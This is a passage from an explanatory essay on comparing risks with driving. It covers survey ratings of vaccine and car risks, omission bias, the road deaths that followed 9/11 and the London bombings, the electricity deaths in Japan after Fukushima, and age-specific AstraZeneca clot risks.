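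The replication gave a similar result. Mean perceived risk was 50 for motor vehicles and 20 for vaccinations, and only electric power and surgery scored higher than vaccinations for benefit. The trait ratings show where the two hazards differ, with nuclear power for comparison:

| Trait, from 1 to 7 | Motor vehicles | Vaccinations | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 3.04 | 3.80 | 5.08 |
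| Delayed | 2.23 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Not known to those exposed | 2.14 | 4.27 | 3.59 |
| Not known to science | 2.15 | 2.68 | 2.47 |
| Controllable | 4.41 | 3.71 | 2.19 |
| Old | 5.70 | 4.34 | 3.73 |
| Kills many at once | 4.10 | 2.56 | 5.97 |
| Dreaded | 2.56 | 2.57 | 5.28 |
| Likely to be fatal | 4.68 | 3.28 | 5.71 |

Subjects dreaded vaccinations no more than cars, but they thought vaccine harms were slower to appear and less familiar to the people exposed to them. Both traits belong to the factor called unknown risk. Across the 30 hazards, perceived risk fell by about 4.5 points for each unit of unknown risk and rose by about 4.4 for each unit of dread. It is therefore hard to argue that people generally inflate a risk because it is unfamiliar. In a separate analysis of the nine traits, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that newness by itself went with higher perceived risk, but newness is so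 closely tied to being poorly understood that 30 hazards are probably too few to separate their effects.

The answers about acceptable risk bear on Premise 2. Subjects who had judged risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, and those who had judged benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. The figures for vaccinations were 1.6 and 1.9. Dividing 50 by 7.9 gives an acceptable risk of 6.3 for motor vehicles, well below the 20 that subjects thought vaccinations already had. Someone with these opinions could reply to the argument from driving that they tolerate the present risk of driving but don't consider it acceptable.

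The exact multiples are not very reliable. The same subjects wanted skiing to be 12 or 7 times safer, yet thought the risk from handguns, the highest on the list, was about right. The questionnaire also defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth its cost, which is a judgment about public policy. A commuter can want safer cars and better roads and still think today's drive is worth the risk, so the answers don't refute Premise 2 if "accept" means only thinking a risk is worth taking.

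Recent polling confirms that people do not overlook the danger of driving. News reports in 2026 that car crashes are the world's most widely feared threat drew on the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In the foundation's *The quiet hazards* (2026), road accidents are the most common specific answer when people name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. Only 14 percent of adults gave that answer, however, and 15 percent could not name a risk. In the United States, 34 percent named road accidents, according to Gallup's *Americans Lead World in Viewing Politics as Risk to Safety*.

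The claim about fear comes from another question in the poll, which asked how worried people were about each of ten everyday hazards. About three-quarters were worried about serious harm from traffic, a higher share than for any other hazard. Lloyd's Register Foundation also found that 15 percent of adults had suffered serious harm on the road in the past two years and 27 percent knew someone who had. That makes road accidents easy to recall for anyone who judges risks by what has happened to them or people they know. But vaccination was not among the ten hazards, so the poll cannot show whether people fear it more than traffic.

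Together, these results are evidence against the cliché that the average person fears vaccines and ignores cars. But the 2013 ratings predate Covid, and people view some vaccines more favorably than others. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 88 percent of Americans thought the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweighed its risks, but only 62 percent thought so of the Covid vaccines.

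### Harm caused by acting

Even someone who thinks a vaccine is safer than the disease may hesitate to use it. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked subjects to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and subjects gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their child. Anyone concerned only with the child's survival should accept any rate below 10. Many subjects set limits well below that, averaging about 5.

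A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, which would raise the child's chance of death by 4 in 10,000, or 400 micromorts, as much as five years of the 30-mile commute. Ritov and Baron attributed such answers to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Some subjects said they would be more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for one from the flu.

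Missing information made subjects even more reluctant to vaccinate. In one version, the vaccine could kill only children in a certain risk group, and no test could show which children those were. Subjects' willingness fell, although the overall death rate was the same and parents who could not learn whether their child was in the group had no reason to decide differently. Their willingness did not change when the risk group was for the flu instead. This resembles ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, except that here subjects knew the overall probability. Waiting for a missing fact before acting is sensible if the fact will become available. Ritov and Baron suggested that people follow this rule even when nobody can supply the fact.

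In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb challenged the main finding, arguing that Ritov and Baron's method of asking for a limit had exaggerated the reluctance. In Connolly and Reb's own experiments, most people did not favor inaction. Subjects chose largely according to which outcome they expected to regret more. Omission bias is therefore better seen as a tendency in some people than as a general feature of vaccination decisions.

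Omission bias also cannot explain by itself why a person drives but refuses a vaccine, because driving and vaccinating are both acts. The bias affects the choice between the vaccine and the disease, and comparing the vaccine with driving leaves out the disease. A parent who worries about causing harm may agree that the dose is less dangerous than the car ride and still feel that refusing it leaves them blameless.

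### Individuals and groups behind the averages

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the psychometric method seems to explain so much because it analyzes averages. When he looked at individual answers, the usual traits accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each person's ratings of dread and of risk both contain a component that everyone shares, plus a personal component with the same variance, and that the personal components are unrelated. For one person, the correlation between the two ratings across hazards is

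1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

so dread accounts for 25 percent of the variance in perceived risk. Averaging over 75 people divides the personal variance by 75, and the correlation becomes

1 ÷ (1 + 1/75) ≈ 0.987

which corresponds to 97 percent. No individual's judgments have become any more orderly.

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested this by asking 382 people to rate 24 activities, some related to newer concerns such as fake news online. Dread risk and unknown risk appeared clearly in the averaged data but had only modest support in the individual data. Averages can also hide a relationship between risk and benefit. Individuals who saw more benefit in an activity saw much less risk in it, whereas Fox-Glassman and Weber had found no relationship between average risk and average benefit. Part of this difference may come from the design,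 because everyone in the 2025 study rated both risk and benefit and may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

A minority may therefore rate the risk of vaccines far higher than the average rating of 20. Doctors usually compare the risk with driving when they talk to people who are already hesitant, and the average is a poor guide to how those people rate it.

Some differences in how individuals judge risk follow the values of the groups they belong to. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues call this cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the outlook of one's group. People who prize free enterprise, for example, have a motive to doubt that industry is dangerous, because admitting the danger would invite regulation.

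Kahan's group, which included Slovic, tested the idea on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. Some American states had considered requiring the vaccine for schoolgirls. In an experiment with about 1,500 Americans, published in 2010, people who favored traditional hierarchies and individual self-reliance saw more risk in the vaccine than people who favored equality and collective responsibility. Reading arguments for and against vaccination widened this difference. In another condition, the arguments came from fictional experts whose photographs and publications hinted at their values. The groups were most divided when the expert arguing each group's usual position seemed to share that group's values, and the division largely disappeared when the experts switched sides.

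Sjöberg found earlier theories of this kind unconvincing too, because broad measures of cultural outlook explained only a small part of the variation in perceived risk. But cultural cognition is about why two people disagree about the same vaccine, while the psychometric method is about why most people feel differently about vaccines and reactors, so the two do not really compete. The HPV experiment also suggests that a single hazard can become a mark of group loyalty even when broad outlook has little effect on how people see most other hazards.

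### Error or value

Premise 3, that size alone counts, holds only if none of these influences *should* affect a decision. In *Risk within reason*, a 1990 article in *Science*, the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi treated many judgments that depart from the death toll as mistakes. They thought society gave too much weight to rare but conspicuous risks, to harms from action and to new technologies, and too little to voluntary risks such as driving. Sunstein accepts that some deaths may be worse than others, but he similarly argues that when the public disagrees with experts, it is usually because the public relies on mental shortcuts and has the facts wrong.

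Slovic (1987) defended the public's view of risk, arguing that lay people sometimes lack information but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that death counts leave out, such as fairness between those who benefit and those who bear the danger. Friedman (2014) offers some support for this. In a survey of 3,000 people about 100 life-threatening risks, people's estimates of deaths correlated with actual deaths at 0.82, yet those estimates explained relatively little about which risks they wanted the government to reduce. Friedman attributes their priorities mainly to judgments about which victims deserve protection and where government should intervene. Those are reasons for spending public money to reduce one danger before another, but they do not obviously apply to someone deciding whether to have a vaccine.

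Nuclear power is a good test, because League members ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 hazards while experts put it 20th. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching materials, reprints the yearly American death tolls that League members estimated in 1976, beside technical estimates:

| Hazard | Technical estimate | League's estimate | League's rank for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 100 | 20 | 1 |
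| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 2 |
| Vaccinations | 10 | 65 | 30 |

League members estimated that nuclear power caused 20 deaths, their lowest figure for any of the 30 risks, so it would have come last if they had ranked risks by their own death tolls. Their estimate was also too low, although the technical estimates ranged from 16 to 600. A simple version of the error view therefore fails, because the true figure would have given them more reason to worry. By contrast, their estimate for vaccinations was more than six times too high, yet they still ranked vaccinations last for risk.

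A better explanation is that people were thinking about a disaster rather than an ordinary year. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in 1979 that lay subjects expected roughly 100 times as many nuclear deaths in an especially bad year as in an ordinary one. For the League, that comes to about 2,000 deaths, still far below the toll from cars. But more than a quarter of respondents expected 100,000 deaths or more in such a year. They saw cars as worse in every normal year but reactors as worse at the extreme, a pattern like Kaplan and Garrick's crossing curves.

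Such a judgment mixes fact and value. The probability of an accident that kills 100,000 people is a factual matter, and the respondents may have been badly wrong about it. Probability neglect may also have influenced their answers. But people can reasonably disagree about whether one accident that kills 100,000 is worse than 100,000 separate crashes, since the accident could also destroy whole communities.

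One way to test Slovic's explanation against Sunstein's would be to give people a probability they believed and see whether their rankings changed. An accident that would kill 100,000 people, with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, adds only 0.1 expected deaths annually. A member of the League of Women Voters who moved nuclear power down her list after learning this would have been relying on a factual error, while one who kept it at the top would have other reasons. The rankings alone do not show how many members were in each group, so they are consistent with both explanations.

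In the nuclear example, the best argument against judging risks by counting deaths is that many people could die at once. That argument has little force for vaccines, because any deaths they cause happen one at a time. Involuntariness matters if the government makes a vaccine compulsory, but much less if patients can decline it. Delayed effects and poor understanding may be good reasons for caution, but mainly because they cast doubt on whether anyone has measured the risk properly. A patient who raises them is questioning Premise 1, and could still agree that the smaller of two well-measured risks is better to take.

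## Travel after terrorist attacks: taking an everyday risk to avoid a rare one

Someone who refuses to fly usually still wants to make the trip. If they drive instead, they swap the risk of a plane crash for the risk of a car crash. This is risk substitution, in which avoiding one hazard means taking on another. Pausing a vaccine is another example, because people then face the disease without it.

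Comparing a risk with that of driving is more useful when driving is the alternative. If a traveler is choosing between flying and driving from Boston to Washington, the extra danger of one is a direct reason not to choose it. The argument from driving compares risks that are not alternatives. A patient can have a vaccine and also drive to work, so knowing which is more dangerous does not settle whether to have the vaccine.

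The best-known evidence comes from the months after September 11, 2001, when hijackers destroyed four airliners. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, suggested that fear of another such attack went on to kill people on the roads. His hypothesis has three steps:

1. Americans flew less after the attacks.
2. Some of those who stayed off planes drove instead.
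3. More people died on the road as a result.

Airline records can show that people flew less after the attacks. Nobody records the trips that people planned to fly but then drove, so Gigerenzer relied on national estimates of miles driven as evidence of the switch to driving. The government counts road deaths, but attributing some of them to the switch requires estimating how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, and ruling out other causes.

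### Estimates of the extra road deaths

For his first estimate, Gigerenzer compared road deaths in October through December 2001 with the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000, as Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* explains. The 2001 total was 353 higher. He put the number of passengers killed on the four flights at 256.

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the analysis to a full year. Airline passenger miles were 20, 17 and 12 percent lower in the last three months of 2001 than a year before. Driving grew faster than it had earlier in 2001, especially on rural interstates, which carry much of the long-distance traffic:

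| Period | Growth in miles driven over a year earlier, all roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | 0.9% | 1% |
| October to December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

He again used 1996 to 2000 as the baseline, but raised it by nine fatal crashes a month because the first eight months of 2001 had averaged that many more. The twelve months from October 2001 then had 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, or 1,595 more deaths at 1.06 deaths per fatal crash. David Myers, another psychologist, was at least right about the direction when he predicted in December 2001 that extra driving would kill about 800 people in 2002.

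Other estimates for the first three months are higher. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan estimated 1,018 extra deaths, nearly three times Gigerenzer's 353. The difference comes mostly from the baseline. Gigerenzer used a five-year average, while Sivak and Flannagan assumed that the change in deaths from the first eight months of 2000 to the same months of 2001 would have continued. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon allowed for weather and other influences and estimated 327 extra deaths a month, or about 980 over the three months.

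Extra driving can't easily account for all of these deaths. If driving would otherwise have kept growing at 0.9 percent, the attacks added about 1.9 percent to the miles driven that autumn. America had between 2,500 and 3,500 fatal crashes a month, or roughly 9,000 in three months, so 1.9 percent more driving would add about 170. Gigerenzer's surplus for the quarter was 317. Blalock and his colleagues found a similar gap, since extra miles explained only about 185 of their 327 deaths a month. Either driving also became more dangerous per mile, or something unrelated to the attacks raised the toll.

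### Stress as a rival explanation

Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalyzed the last three months of 2001 and found no significant national increase in either miles driven or deaths. On miles, they disputed what counts as normal growth. According to *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* by Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), driving in a given month between 1970 and 2004 was on average 2.91 percent higher than in the same month of the previous year. By that standard, the 2.9 percent rise Gigerenzer reported for autumn 2001 in his first paper was ordinary, and the 0.9 percent rise earlier that year was unusually small.

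Su and colleagues divided the country into three regions and found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where fatal crashes involving a citation for alcohol or drugs also increased. They proposed that people living near the attacks were under more stress and drove worse. If so, the attacks caused road deaths, but the victims had not chosen a more dangerous way to travel, so telling people that flying is safer would not have saved them.

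Gigerenzer's claim that road traffic returned to normal after a year has a further problem. His growth figures compare each month with the same month a year earlier, so from October 2002 they compare traffic with months that were already high. Traffic on rural interstates that winter was only 0.2 percent below its raised level of the winter before. If frightened flyers had caused the increase and then gone back to flying, traffic should have fallen by more than 2 percent. His hypothesis does not easily explain why fatal crashes, which he measured against a fixed baseline, dropped back while most of the extra driving apparently continued.

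In 2012 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied to Su's group with figures for each state and Washington, D.C. In the last quarter of 2001, monthly driving per inhabitant rose by an average of 27.2 miles from a year earlier, compared with a rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. They also pointed out that Su's test of the national mileage used only nine monthly totals. It had a 23 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the data, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that there was none.

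The state figures also helped distinguish the two explanations. If stress near New York was the main cause, deaths should have risen most in nearby states, but the correlation between distance and the rise in deaths was only −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. Deaths rose more where driving rose more (a correlation of 0.42), and driving rose more in states with more miles of major highway per inhabitant (0.45). Rural highways accounted for the link between highways and driving, as one would expect if people were replacing flights with long drives. Stress probably still played some part, since deaths per mile driven rose 4.2 percent across the states and 10.7 percent in the Northeast.

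None of this identifies anyone who gave up a flight and died in a car. Oliver Kuss's letter *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* makes this objection to the 2004 paper. The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals did from group totals. Flying could fall and road deaths could rise in the same autumn even if everyone who stopped flying stayed at home. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for state-by-state figures than for one national total, but the state figures are still totals. To answer Kuss, someone would have to examine individual deaths and find out where the victims were going.

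The evidence on who died is incomplete and mixed. Sivak and Flannagan found that most of the extra deaths happened on local roads and that a disproportionate share were pedestrians and cyclists, which is hard to explain by a simple switch from planes to interstates. Blalock and his colleagues found that deaths rose more among people driving outside their home state, which fits such a switch well.

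The fall in flying is therefore certain, though fear was not the only reason, since new security checks also made flying slower. Some people probably drove instead, but nobody knows how many. Road deaths in late 2001 probably exceeded the normal number by several hundred. The figure of 1,595 is better understood as an estimate of all the extra road deaths in a year, from any cause, though people often quote it as the number killed by fear of flying.

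### Madrid and London

Avoiding a frightening form of transport does not always lead to more deaths elsewhere. On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Alejandro López-Rousseau found that Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but that road traffic and road deaths also fell. Gigerenzer suggests that this was because Spaniards relied less on cars, had better public transport to return to, and had lived with terrorism for decades. These explanations are plausible, but he offered them after seeing the result, and data from one country cannot show which is right.

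London is a better test because Ayton and colleagues could study a substitute other than driving. On July 7, 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. Few commuters to central London could easily switch to driving, because drivers paid a daily charge to enter the area and parking was scarce, but newspapers reported a surge in bicycle sales. Cycling in London killed about 153 people per billion trips, compared with 9 for the underground, and most of the underground deaths were suicides or followed trespassing on the line.

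To estimate what would have happened without the bombs, the researchers fitted a separate trend line to each four-week period of the year, using other years' figures, and used it to predict the value for 2005–06. This allows for both the seasons and long-term growth. After the attacks, passengers made 733.2 million underground journeys, 7.1 percent fewer than the predicted 788.8 million, and the shortfall lasted long after full service resumed in early August. Counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6 percent higher than predicted. In the second half of the year, 1,604 cyclists were killed or injured, 214 more than the predicted 1,390, while casualties in cars did not rise.

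Underground journeys and cycling in London both stayed close to predicted levels until the bombings, which makes a switch to cycling more convincing than the switch to driving in America. The casualty figure is less certain. Cyclist casualties were already 2.8 percent above prediction in the first half of the year, and if that excess had continued, the attacks would account for about 175 casualties rather than 214. In an average year 16 London cyclists died and 3,452 were injured, so 214 more casualties would include about one death. The London data are good evidence that people substitute one risk for another after an attack, but they don't support the idea that the substitution kills more people than the attack did.

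### Electricity after Fukushima

Government policy can also substitute an everyday risk for a rare one. In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and within 14 months Japan had shut down all its reactors. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, which raised the price of electricity by up to 38 percent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) asked whether people then died because they could not afford to keep warm.

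Neidell and colleagues relied on electricity prices having risen more in regions that had used more nuclear power. With data from Japan's 21 largest cities, they estimated that a 10 percent rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3 percent two months later, and that freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. They estimated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so the same effect across the country would mean over 4,500 deaths. Other researchers had projected about 130 eventual deaths from the radiation, and a newspaper survey attributed 1,232 to the evacuation. Neidell and colleagues concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

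He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, object that higher prices explain only about 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use. The government had also run large campaigns asking people to save power, especially by using less air conditioning, with higher targets for regions that had lost more nuclear capacity. He and Tanaka estimate that these campaigns led to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, with the greatest danger in summer, when Neidell and colleagues had found no effect of price. Neidell's group tried to account for such campaigns when estimating electricity use, by adjusting for national policy month by month and for a lasting change in each city after the earthquake. If He and Tanaka are right, the shutdown led to more deaths than the price study suggests, and many of them resulted from how the government handled the shortage.

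Comparing either toll with the deaths from Fukushima is also a misleading way to judge the decision to close other reactors, because closing them could not undo an accident that had already happened. The relevant number is how many deaths the closures prevented, which depends on how likely another accident was and how bad it would have been. The 1,232 evacuation deaths complicate the comparison further, since they too resulted from people avoiding a danger.

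### What travelers could have known in 2001

Avoiding planes in the autumn of 2001 may have been less foolish than it looks in hindsight. Gigerenzer cites Sivak and Flannagan's estimate that a nonstop flight is about as dangerous as driving 12 miles, but that estimate describes flying in normal times. Nobody outside al-Qaeda knew that autumn whether more hijackings were coming, so the safety record of earlier years was a doubtful guide to the risk of flying.

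One can still ask how bad the threat had to be before driving became safer. Take a trip of 600 miles. At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the drive carries 6.6 micromorts and the normal flight, equivalent to 12 miles, carries 0.13. Terrorism would have to add about 6.5 micromorts per flight to make them equal. If airlines made 25,000 flights a day, a round number for American domestic flying, and everyone aboard a hijacked plane died, that would require

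25,000 × 6.5 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.16 planes a day

or about one every six days. The answer is rough. American roads as a whole were more dangerous in 2001 than they are now, but interstates are safer than the average road.

A week after four hijackings in one morning, someone might reasonably have feared more attacks on that scale. By December that fear was much harder to defend. If terrorists had been destroying planes at random times, averaging one a week, the chance of four weeks passing without an attack would have been about 2 percent, and the actual gap was much longer. Terrorists plan their attacks and may wait, so the gap was weaker evidence than this calculation implies. But a traveler who still drove because it seemed safer was probably wrong about the size of the risks.

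Some travelers may have known that driving was riskier and driven anyway. The extra 6.5 micromorts are about what a person with a 30-mile daily commute takes on in 20 working days. Someone who would have spent the flight in terror could sensibly accept that risk to avoid flying, and someone who canceled the trip took on no road risk. Such choices could add up to a large death toll only because so many people made them, and the toll does not show that each person chose badly.

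## When a comparison with driving is sound and when it misleads

The danger of driving gave a traveler in 2001 a direct reason to fly. The argument from driving uses the same danger to draw a conclusion about a vaccine, and that step depends on Premise 3, that anyone who accepts a risk should accept any smaller one.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this is bad reasoning. His *Fallacies of risk* (2004) describes ten mistakes that are common in public debate. The first, the "sheer size fallacy", is the argument from driving without Premise 3. "Fallacy" may not be quite the right word, since adding that premise makes the argument valid. But the premise is false, and there are several ways to show it.

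### Objections to Premise 3

Premise 3 puts no limit on how many risks a person should accept. The 30-mile commute carries 76 micromorts a year. Suppose an employer asks a commuter to take on a hundred new hazards, each at 75 micromorts a year. Each is smaller than the commute, so by Premise 3 the commuter should accept them all, which brings the total chance of death to about 1 in 130 every year. A defender could apply the premise to totals instead, so that people should accept new risks until the sum reaches some limit, but the risk of driving doesn't determine what that limit should be. A better reply is that a single dose at one micromort hardly changes anybody's total. That is true, so the objection refutes Premise 3 as a general rule but gives no one a reason to refuse one dose.

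Different risks also bring different benefits. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that people choose between courses of action and accept or reject risks only as part of that choice. A driver may take an extra risk to pass a slow car, then put off the trip home until well after the bars have closed. Fischhoff would rather drop the phrase "acceptable level of risk" because it makes people forget what the risk was for.

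The premise is much more plausible if it mentions the benefit and says that anyone who accepts a risk for some benefit should accept a smaller risk for a benefit at least as great. Someone who drives 91 miles to have dinner with a friend takes a risk of about one micromort, and it would be odd for them to refuse the same risk for protection against a dangerous disease. But the revised argument also needs a premise about how much good the vaccine does, which can't be established from road statistics.

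A figure about road risks also can't show whether there is a better option than the vaccine. Hansson holds that a comparison can directly guide a decision only if it is between alternatives in that decision. Someone deciding whether to allow a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with using none. Knowing that lightning kills more people doesn't help. Even a tiny risk is a bad choice if another option does the same job with less risk. Under Hansson's rule, governments can still compare vaccines with road repairs when deciding how to save the most lives, if the two compete for the same money, because they are then alternatives in one decision.

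The remaining objection is about consent. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson points out that taking a risk, running one and imposing one on others are morally different even when the probabilities are equal. Someone who drives has agreed, at most, to the risks of driving, and a factory owner cannot treat that as permission to expose them to a smaller risk from air pollution. Fischhoff gives the example of two people who live beside the same plant and may face equal risks from it. One is a middle-aged employee who chose the house because it was cheap and close to work. The other is a child who had no say in living there and whose parents could not afford to leave when the plant arrived.

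Hansson admits that requiring everyone's actual consent would go too far, because a single objector could then stop all driving in a town. He proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving may well pass this test. The factory may too, depending on what its neighbors get from the arrangement, but it would not pass merely because its emissions kill fewer people than cars do. The objection matters less for a vaccine that an adult is free to decline than for compulsory vaccination or the vaccination of children.

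A comparison with driving can convey how large a risk is and rebut an objection based only on its size, but it cannot by itself justify accepting the risk. Suppose a man says that he would never take a one-in-a-million chance of death. If he has the 30-mile commute, he takes that chance about every three working days, so he must give up either his principle or driving. He may still have other good reasons to refuse the vaccine.

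### Conditions for a fair comparison of size

Even a comparison meant only to show how large a risk is can get the size wrong. For the comparison to be fair, the two figures should cover the same outcome, exposure, population and time window, and be based on evidence of similar quality.

Comparing the chance of a clot with the chance of dying on the road makes the vaccine look more dangerous than it is, because about three-quarters of the first British clot patients survived. Comparing only deaths leaves out the serious injuries some of those survivors had, which makes the vaccine look safer than it is, although many crash survivors are also seriously injured.

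Exposure is harder to match, because no particular number of miles corresponds to a dose. The best approach is probably to give a conversion, such as 91 miles per micromort, and let readers apply it to their own driving. Some comparisons also include a hidden condition. *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* reports that an English person aged 55 to 64 who catches the virus is over 200 times as likely to die of it as to die in a car accident in a year. This is correct, but it assumes infection, so anyone who is still uninfected has to multiply the risk from the virus by the chance of catching it.

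The choice of population can change a figure just as much. For their table of everyday dangers, Maity and colleagues calculated the risk of cycling by assuming that 10 percent of Canadians cycle. If 20 percent do, the risk per cyclist is half as large. The time window also matters, because the known risk of a vaccine comes soon after the dose, while its protection builds up over months. Almost any vaccine would look like a bad idea if only the first week were counted.

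The figure alone doesn't show how good the evidence is, because a counted rate and an assumed rate can both be written as "1 in 10,000". The error in the extinction claim discussed below was to treat an assumed rate as a counted one.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine by age

The decision whether to use the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine shows how well a comparison with driving works in practice. Cambridge University's Winton Centre, which specialized in communicating risk, used the 79 British reports of clots up to the end of March 2021 to estimate how common clots were at each age. In *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), it compared these estimates with the number of intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks, because it considered such an admission comparable in seriousness to a clot.

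The Winton Centre's figures in the table come from The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). They are based on a low infection rate of 2 new cases per 10,000 people a day, about the British rate in March 2021. The figures do not include deaths from clots, so the third column uses an assumed fatality rate of 24 percent at every age, the rate in the first 79 cases.

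| Age | Clots per million people | Estimated clot deaths, in micromorts | Equivalent days of the 30-mile commute | Intensive-care admissions prevented per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 11 | 2.6 | 8 | 8 |
| 30–39 | 8 | 1.9 | 6 | 27 |
| 40–49 | 5 | 1.2 | 4 | 57 |
| 50–59 | 4 | 1.0 | 3 | 105 |
| 60–69 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 141 |

The dose was a small risk for everyone when judged by the commute. The commute is American, and 2.6 micromorts is closer to a month of average risk on Britain's safer roads, but that is still a small risk. A writer for UnHerd made a similar comparison at the time, estimating that a 20-year-old's risk of dying from the vaccine was about the same as the risk from six months of crossing the road, which he was happy to do. Under Premise 3, any regular commuter in the table should have had the dose.

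The official advice, however, depended on age. On April 7, 2021, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the British government, said that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have another vaccine if one was available. The last column shows the reason. Among people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented about 70 intensive-care admissions for every clot it caused, but among people in their twenties, it caused slightly more clots than the admissions it prevented.

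The same figures show how long it was worth waiting for a safer vaccine. At the low infection rate, each week without protection meant about 8.8 extra admissions per million people in their sixties (141 ÷ 16), so a delay of less than two days did as much harm as the clots. For people in their twenties, a week meant only 0.5 extra admissions per million, so the delay would have had to last 22 weeks to do as much harm as the clots. The low infection rate might not have lasted that long.

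A higher infection rate changes the answer. The Winton Centre estimated that at a medium rate of 6 cases per 10,000 people a day, the vaccine would prevent 22 admissions per million people in their twenties. The rate was about 20 per 10,000 at the height of Britain's second wave. Scaling the estimate in proportion gives about 73 admissions prevented, compared with the same 11 clots. The dose would have been just as dangerous compared with the commute, but a 25-year-old with no other vaccine available would have had a good reason to take it.

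The figures for deaths tell much the same story. The study of infection fatality rates found that Covid killed about 40 in a million infected people under 35, and about 7,500 in a million of those aged 55 to 64. At the low rate, about 2.2 percent of people would catch the virus in 16 weeks. If the vaccine prevented 80 percent of deaths, the figure the Winton Centre used for intensive care, it would save the average person under 35

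40 × 0.022 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7 micromorts

which is less than the 2.6 that the clots cost people in their twenties. At the high rate it would save about 7. Someone aged 55 to 64 would gain about 130 micromorts at the low rate and 1,300 at the high one, for a clot risk of about one. The figure for the youngest group includes children, whom Covid rarely killed, so it understates the benefit to a 28-year-old.

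In the following weeks, the British infection rate fell to about 0.6 per 10,000 a day, according to the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021). At that rate, 16 weeks of protection would keep about 8 in every million people in their thirties out of intensive care, no more than the number of clots in the table. By April 28, NHS England (2021) had counted 242 suspected clot cases after 22.6 million first doses, or nearly 11 per million, up from the earlier estimate of four.

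On May 7 the committee extended its preference for vaccines other than AstraZeneca's to healthy people in their thirties. JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) says that this advice depended on low infection rates, a supply of other vaccines, and a vaccination program that could keep up its speed. If any of these got worse, people in their thirties would be better off with any authorized vaccine than with none. None of these conditions involves comparing the risk of clots with an everyday danger.

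Many countries paused the vaccine after the first reports of clots, according to The Canberra Times. Whether that was wise depended on the infection rate, the other vaccines available and the age of the people waiting. On the British figures for low infection, a two-week pause would prevent two clots per million people in their sixties but lead to about 18 extra intensive-care admissions. Among people in their twenties, it would lead to one extra admission per million. Denmark, which paused the vaccine in March and dropped it in April, had the epidemic under control, had already vaccinated many of its most vulnerable people and had other vaccines.

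Australia had even less infection. The low-risk scenario in its official guidance, *Weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm* (2021), assumed 29 infections per 100,000 people in 16 weeks. Britain's low rate comes to about 2,240 on the same measure. Some of that gap may reflect infections that Australia did not detect, but if the whole gap were real, it would reduce the benefit for people in their sixties from 141 admissions prevented per million to about 2, the same as the number of clots. In June 2021, Australia began recommending a different vaccine for everyone under 60. So Britain and Australia could agree about how dangerous the vaccine was and still reasonably give a 55-year-old different advice.

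### When the drive to the clinic matters

The benefit of a vaccine can be so small that the risk of driving to get it matters. In 2015 a commenter on an internet forum made this comparison for the meningococcal vaccine, which protects against a rare and dangerous infection. The commenter estimated that, for an adult outside the main risk groups, the vaccine lowers the chance of getting the disease by less than one in a million a year. About a tenth of cases are fatal, so the vaccine lowers the risk of death by less than 0.1 micromorts a year. A 10-mile round trip to the clinic carries a risk of 0.11 micromorts at the 2025 American rate, slightly more than the vaccine prevents in a year.

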